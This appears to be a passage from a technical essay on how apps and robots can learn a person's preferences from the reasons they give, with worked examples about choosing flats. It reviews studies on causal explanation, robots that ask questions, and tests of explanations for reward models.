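Suppose a is 1, b is 4 and c is 0, and strength is the effect size computed with stability s = 0.73. When flat A needs both advantages, the log odds of naming the quiet rather than the commute are −0.5 + 4 × 0.67, or about 2.2. This gives the nine-to-one ratio that advantage weighting could explain only by giving the quiet much more weight than the commute. The table omits the rare answers that mention the rent.

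| Contribution of the rent | Names the quiet, contribution only | Names the quiet, combined formula |
|---|---|---|
| −3.2 | 38% | 90% |
| −1.8 | 38% | 1% |
| −1 | 38% | 13% |

The same person should therefore switch reasons when only the rent changes, which would be easy to test.

An app that uses the combined formula learns less from each answer. The swapped weights exchange the true contributions of the commute and the quiet. "Because it's quiet" now multiplies the odds in favour of the swapped weights over the true ones by only 1.07, compared with 1.65 under advantage weighting. "Because it's close to work" is unexpected and so more informative, favouring the true weights by a factor of 2.5. After nine mentions of the quiet and one of the commute, the app slightly favours the true weights, by 1.4 to 1, whereas advantage weighting would favour the swapped ones by 55 to 1. But the app would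 need about 85 answers to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the true weights, even if its coefficients were exactly right.

To estimate the coefficients, researchers need stated reasons from people whose weights they already know, because doubling the coefficient a has the same effect on the first term as doubling all the weights. They could assign participants a reward function, as Peng and colleagues did with mushrooms, or estimate weights from many choices, as Morris and colleagues did with rental homes. Researchers know assigned weights exactly, but people may explain choices based on an assigned reward differently from choices based on their own tastes. Errors in estimated weights would tend to make the estimate of a too small.

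They also need situations in which the three terms change separately.

| Coefficient | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| a (contribution) | how much the person values each advantage | which advantages the flat needs in order to win, and the listener |
| b (causal strength) | the rent, or how common each feature is | the contributions of the commute and the quiet, and the listener |
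| c (informativeness) | what the listener knows or will do | the flats, the city and the person's weights |

Without the last row, b and c would be hard to tell apart. If the friend is looking for a similar flat at the same rent, both terms favour naming the quiet. If the friend has to choose between quiet and a short commute on the person's behalf, informativeness favours naming the commute, while causal strength still favours naming the quiet.

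The extra terms have drawbacks. The app needs the estimates that advantage weighting avoids, and the log probability is no longer concave, because causal strength can jump when a small change in the weights makes a feature pivotal. The formula also assumes that each person compromises among the three considerations. If some people always name the largest contribution and others always name the rarest factor, a mixture of two rules would fit better.

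### Learning people's habits from their reasons

A learner can estimate the coefficients together with the weights instead of fixing the coefficients in advance. Zaidan and Eisner (2008) did this for film reviews in *Modeling Annotators*. People marked each review as positive or negative and highlighted the passages that supported their verdict. The program learned a weight for each of 17,744 words, positive for words that suggest a good review and negative for words that suggest a bad one.

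Their model multiplies two probabilities, as in the Bayesian formula for choices and reasons. The first is the probability of the verdict given the weights. The second is the probability of the highlighting given the weights, the verdict and a few numbers that describe the annotator's habits. One of these numbers determines how strongly a word's support for the verdict raises the log odds that the annotator highlights it. This is close to advantage weighting with a fitted coefficient, except that the annotator makes a yes-or-no choice for each word and can highlight any number of words.

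Other numbers describe habits unrelated to the weights, such as highlighting whole phrases. If someone highlights "the most gripping", the model can attribute "the" to this habit rather than treat it as a sign of a good film. In a model of named reasons, rarity and the listener's knowledge could similarly explain why someone mentioned the quiet, without giving it a large weight.

The method significantly improved accuracy for every annotator whose results Zaidan and Eisner reported, and it made better use of the highlighting than their earlier method, which did not model the annotator. They also found it useful to model each person's habits separately. However, in an earlier study, highlighting between 5 and 11 passages doubled the time people spent on each review.

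Someone who can highlight eleven passages has to leave out much less than someone who gives one reason. Zaidan and Eisner still considered a similar problem. They suggested that when a review contains a lot of supporting evidence, a lazy annotator may mark only the strongest, and that the model could have an adjustable threshold for each review. They did not include this threshold in their experiments.

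Learning habits and weights together works only if the choices provide enough information about the weights. If the app has only choices between flats like A and B, the nine-to-one ratio fits equally well whether quiet contributes 2.2 more than the commute and rarity has no effect (b = 0), or quiet contributes 0.5 less than the commute and b is 4. Choices between flats like D and E, where quiet competes directly with the commute, would let the app distinguish these explanations.

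### Programs that select causes

Some programs already use a model of causal selection to explain decisions whose causes they can calculate. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a system that explains a self-driving car's actions. When a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, CEMA goes back to a moment before the manoeuvre and simulates 100 ways the traffic could have developed from there. Following the effect size model, it then measures which actions by other vehicles were correlated with the lane change across these simulations.

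CEMA can also explain an action by the car's goals. It compares simulations with and without the lane change, and ranks the parts of the reward, such as travel time, by how much their averages differ. This difference is closer to a contribution than to an effect size, so in practice CEMA uses one rule for outside causes and another for goals. It tells the passenger that changing lanes will shorten the trip and, if the passenger asks why, that the car ahead will be slower.

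Two hundred people rated explanations of four driving scenes on a five-point scale. Each scene had five explanations from CEMA and the 25 best-rated ones that other people had written. CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.3 and the human ones 0.16 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Among participants who did not know which explanations came from CEMA, the gap was 0.22 and statistically significant.

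This is a good result for a program compared with the best human answers. But people rated how good the explanations were, which doesn't show that they would have picked the same causes. The study also didn't compare the effect size model with another selection rule, so a program that named the largest contribution might have scored just as well.

A reward learner would have to run such a program backwards, from the reason a person gave to the weights behind it. For each candidate set of weights, it would simulate the alternatives and calculate how likely the person was to give that reason. With 1,000 candidate sets and 100 simulations for each, interpreting one reason could take 100,000 simulations. CEMA usually found the right causes with far fewer than 100, which would reduce the total.

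*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) connects rewards and causes more directly. Its program estimates a driver's reward weights from a single decision, then simulates what the driver would have done if, for instance, another car had not overtaken. If the driver would have acted differently, the program reports the overtaking as a cause, along with the motive it inferred, such as safety. The drivers don't give reasons, so the program can't learn from stated reasons, but it already contains the weights and simulated alternatives that a causal selection model needs.

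### Asking a narrower question

A better question can remove some of the uncertainty these models are meant to represent. Asking "Why did you choose A rather than B?" instead of "Why did you choose this flat?" specifies the foil. The person still has to choose which of A's two advantages to name, so the app could ask about each one separately, for example "Would you still have taken A if it had been as noisy as B?" The person should answer no to this and to the same question about a longer commute.

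Those two answers are more useful than "because it's quiet", because they show that each advantage was pivotal, and the person can't mention one and omit the other. They still don't show which advantage matters more. The question should also be about a different flat rather than a different person, since participants in the study of optimistic farmers had trouble predicting how a change of outlook would have affected the harvest.

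Alternatively, the app can display its inferences and let users correct them. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. After each of 20 choices, some participants saw three statements about what the choice implied, for example that they love emotional films. One group could keep or remove each statement, and another could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The program selected the three features on which the two options differed most, so participants didn't have to decide what to mention.

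The table shows how much this feedback improved predictions of new choices, compared with the same model without it.

| Type of feedback | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The −0.7 is not distinguishable from zero. Yet participants who kept or removed statements about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one based only on their choices. So an app shouldn't treat a user's approval of its summary as proof that it has learned the right weights.

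### Telling people what to attend to

Some questions fail because the person never considered the feature the learner asks about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied this problem in demonstrations. If someone shows a robot how to carry a mug and the mug's distance from a laptop varies widely, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. Their robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had attended to them. It then says, for instance, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.

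The learner gives each feature an attention coefficient, as in the same group's choice model. It assumes the demonstrator paid little attention to the uncertain features in the first demonstrations and attended mostly to them in the new ones.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm under three conditions. In one, the robot asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first showed what it had learned so far. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about, and the researchers made sure it always named the right one. All participants knew all four objectives from the start. In each condition, they gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The researchers measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of possible rewards.

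| What the robot did before asking | Learner's assumption about attention | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | same for all demonstrations | −0.018 |
| showed its current behaviour | same for all demonstrations | −0.016 |
| named the feature | same for all demonstrations | −0.017 |
| named the feature | new demonstrations focus on that feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature helped only when the learner also changed its assumption about attention. When the researchers used the changed assumption in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The robot still needs to name the feature, because the assumption is justified only if the person has heard which feature to attend to. Otherwise the person could have been concentrating on any of the four features, and the learner would have to guess which one.

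The explanation changed how people taught. Most participants said they had emphasised the named feature, and the other features varied more. After watching the robot's current behaviour, people often misidentified what it had failed to learn. But the explanation didn't reduce their workload, and five people preferred the robot to name the feature while five preferred it to show its behaviour.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, starts again on the poorly taught ones, and assumes irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pairs of movements it expects to learn most from. In simulations, this improved the reward by an average of 13% over a standard method after five questions.

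The researchers also asked 12 people to compare simulated movements, with and without this better starting point, and with and without a request to focus on the poorly taught feature. After ten questions, both the starting point (F = 127) and the request (F = 72) significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. The request also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload. As in the first study, the robot always had correct information about which feature it had learned poorly, so these results don't measure the harm from a wrong diagnosis.

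In the simulations with one poorly taught feature, the request to focus on that feature helped at first, but results got worse as the questions continued. People who consider only the distance from a person don't show how to balance it against keeping the cup upright. One participant in the study was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

If people don't follow the request, the app can draw the wrong conclusion about what they like. Suppose it asks someone to consider only noise, then offers noisy flat D, close to work, and quiet flat E, far from it. If the person still considers the commute, they will choose D 62% of the time. Because the app has set the attention coefficient for the commute to zero, it will conclude that they dislike quiet. It would be safer to offer two flats that differ only in noise, or to let the person weigh everything and have the app assume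 that they do.

### Changing the option and asking again

An app can test a person's stated reason by changing the feature they named. If flat A were as noisy as flat B, the probability of choosing A would fall from 0.57 to 0.23. If the person would still take A every time, the quiet was probably not why they chose it.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with reward models that score chatbot answers. A language model looks at two answers and suggests why one scored higher, for example because it breaks the solution into steps. Another language model then adds steps to the lower-scoring answer and removes them from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reason passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. *RewardExplainer* uses the results to train the first language model to prefer reasons that pass.

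Before this training, reasons that sounded plausible often failed. GPT-4o's reasons passed both tests 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model, while the trained explainers' reasons passed 38% to 48% of the time. A reason can also fail because the rewriting was clumsy or changed something else, so some of the reasons that failed may have been right.

He and colleagues also used the explanations to improve the reward models. They looked for reasons unrelated to quality, such as padding, and added these features to the worse answer in pairs that people had judged. They then retrained the model to keep preferring the better answer. One model's score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 77.8%, compared with 74.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The method resembles Peng and colleagues' swapping method, but adds a check that the preferred answer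 is still better after the change.

The test is harder to use with people. A reward model returns an exact score each time it is queried, whereas a person's choice is partly random and may be influenced by a wish to be consistent with what they said before. If the rent contributed only −1, making flat A noisy would lower the probability of choosing it from 0.92 to 0.73. Most people would choose A both times, even though they value quiet.

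A feature can also pass the test without being the main reason. In the original example, both the quiet and the short commute would pass. To find out which matters more, the app can remove the quiet from one copy of flat A and the short commute from another, and ask which copy the person prefers. This is the choice between flats D and E.

### Reasons written by language models

Developers may want language models to write reasons in place of people, or to predict which reason a person would give. For either use, the model must select causes roughly as people do. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *MoCa*. They collected 144 stories from 20 papers on causal judgement, including the one about the professor and the pens, and asked 25 people per story whether a particular person or event had caused the outcome. They used these answers to class each story as yes, no or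 ambiguous, then checked whether language models gave the same answer.

GPT-4 did best, matching people on 43% of the stories, compared with about a third for random guessing. The models also differed from people in how much weight they gave each factor. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. One version of GPT-3.5 favoured abnormal events even more strongly, and several small models didn't favour them at all. People and GPT-4 gave more weight to broken rules than to rare events, while the same version of GPT-3.5 gave more weight to rare events. Overall agreement with people didn't show this difference, because that version's 41% was almost the same as GPT-4's score.

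These models are long out of date, so their scores are not a reliable guide to how current models behave. The method is still useful, because a developer who wants to generate synthetic reasons with a model can check whether it responds to rarity, rules and the number of causes needed as people do. If the model gives rarity too much weight, a learner trained on its reasons would learn the wrong rule for how people select causes.

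More recent work suggests that language models are good at listing possible reasons. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condensed these into ten features, such as emotional depth for films. Predictions based on these features were more accurate than predictions based on ten random directions in the same network, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. But listing what could matter to people in general is easier than identifying what mattered in one case. Most of GPT-4o's explanations of particular scores failed at least one of He and colleagues' two tests.

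### How much weight should a reason get?

A learner that has no trustworthy selection model can give reasons less influence:

posterior(weights) ∝ prior(weights) × P(choice | weights) × P(named reason | weights, situation)^λ

Here λ ranges from 0, where the learner ignores reasons, to 1, where it applies its selection model in full. With advantage weighting and λ at 0.1, ten repetitions of "because it's quiet" multiply the odds in favour of the wrong weights by 1.65, instead of by 148 at λ = 1. The app then needs about one choice like D against E for every three reasons to get the order right, instead of more than three choices for every reason.

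The experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues support giving feedback only a small influence on the learned weights. Their method pulls the weights towards the values that the feedback implies, with an adjustable strength λ. For the moral dilemmas, the λ that best predicted other people's choices was nearly always between 0.01 and 1, below the 2 that the researchers had used in the live study. Feedback helped most after only a few choices, and helped less as choices accumulated. A small λ is therefore a drawback early on, when an accurate reason is most valuable because the learner knows little else.

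Lowering λ doesn't correct a bias, because even a small λ will eventually lead the app to the wrong weights if its data includes no choices that trade quiet off against the commute. Developers also have to set λ by testing predictions on choices that involve such trade-offs.

In the example with a at 1 and b at 4, one choice between D and E distinguishes the true weights from the swapped ones about as well as three and a half stated reasons. If the comparison takes no longer to answer than "why?", the app should ask for the comparison. The combined formula is more useful when people have already given their reasons and nobody can ask them anything else.

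However, the app has to identify quiet and the commute as the features to compare. A developer can list the candidate features for flats, but nobody can do so for chatbot answers, so a remark such as "it felt condescending" may be the only clue to what the next comparison should vary. Even if the remark is weak evidence about the size of a weight, it can still help the learner avoid many useless questions.
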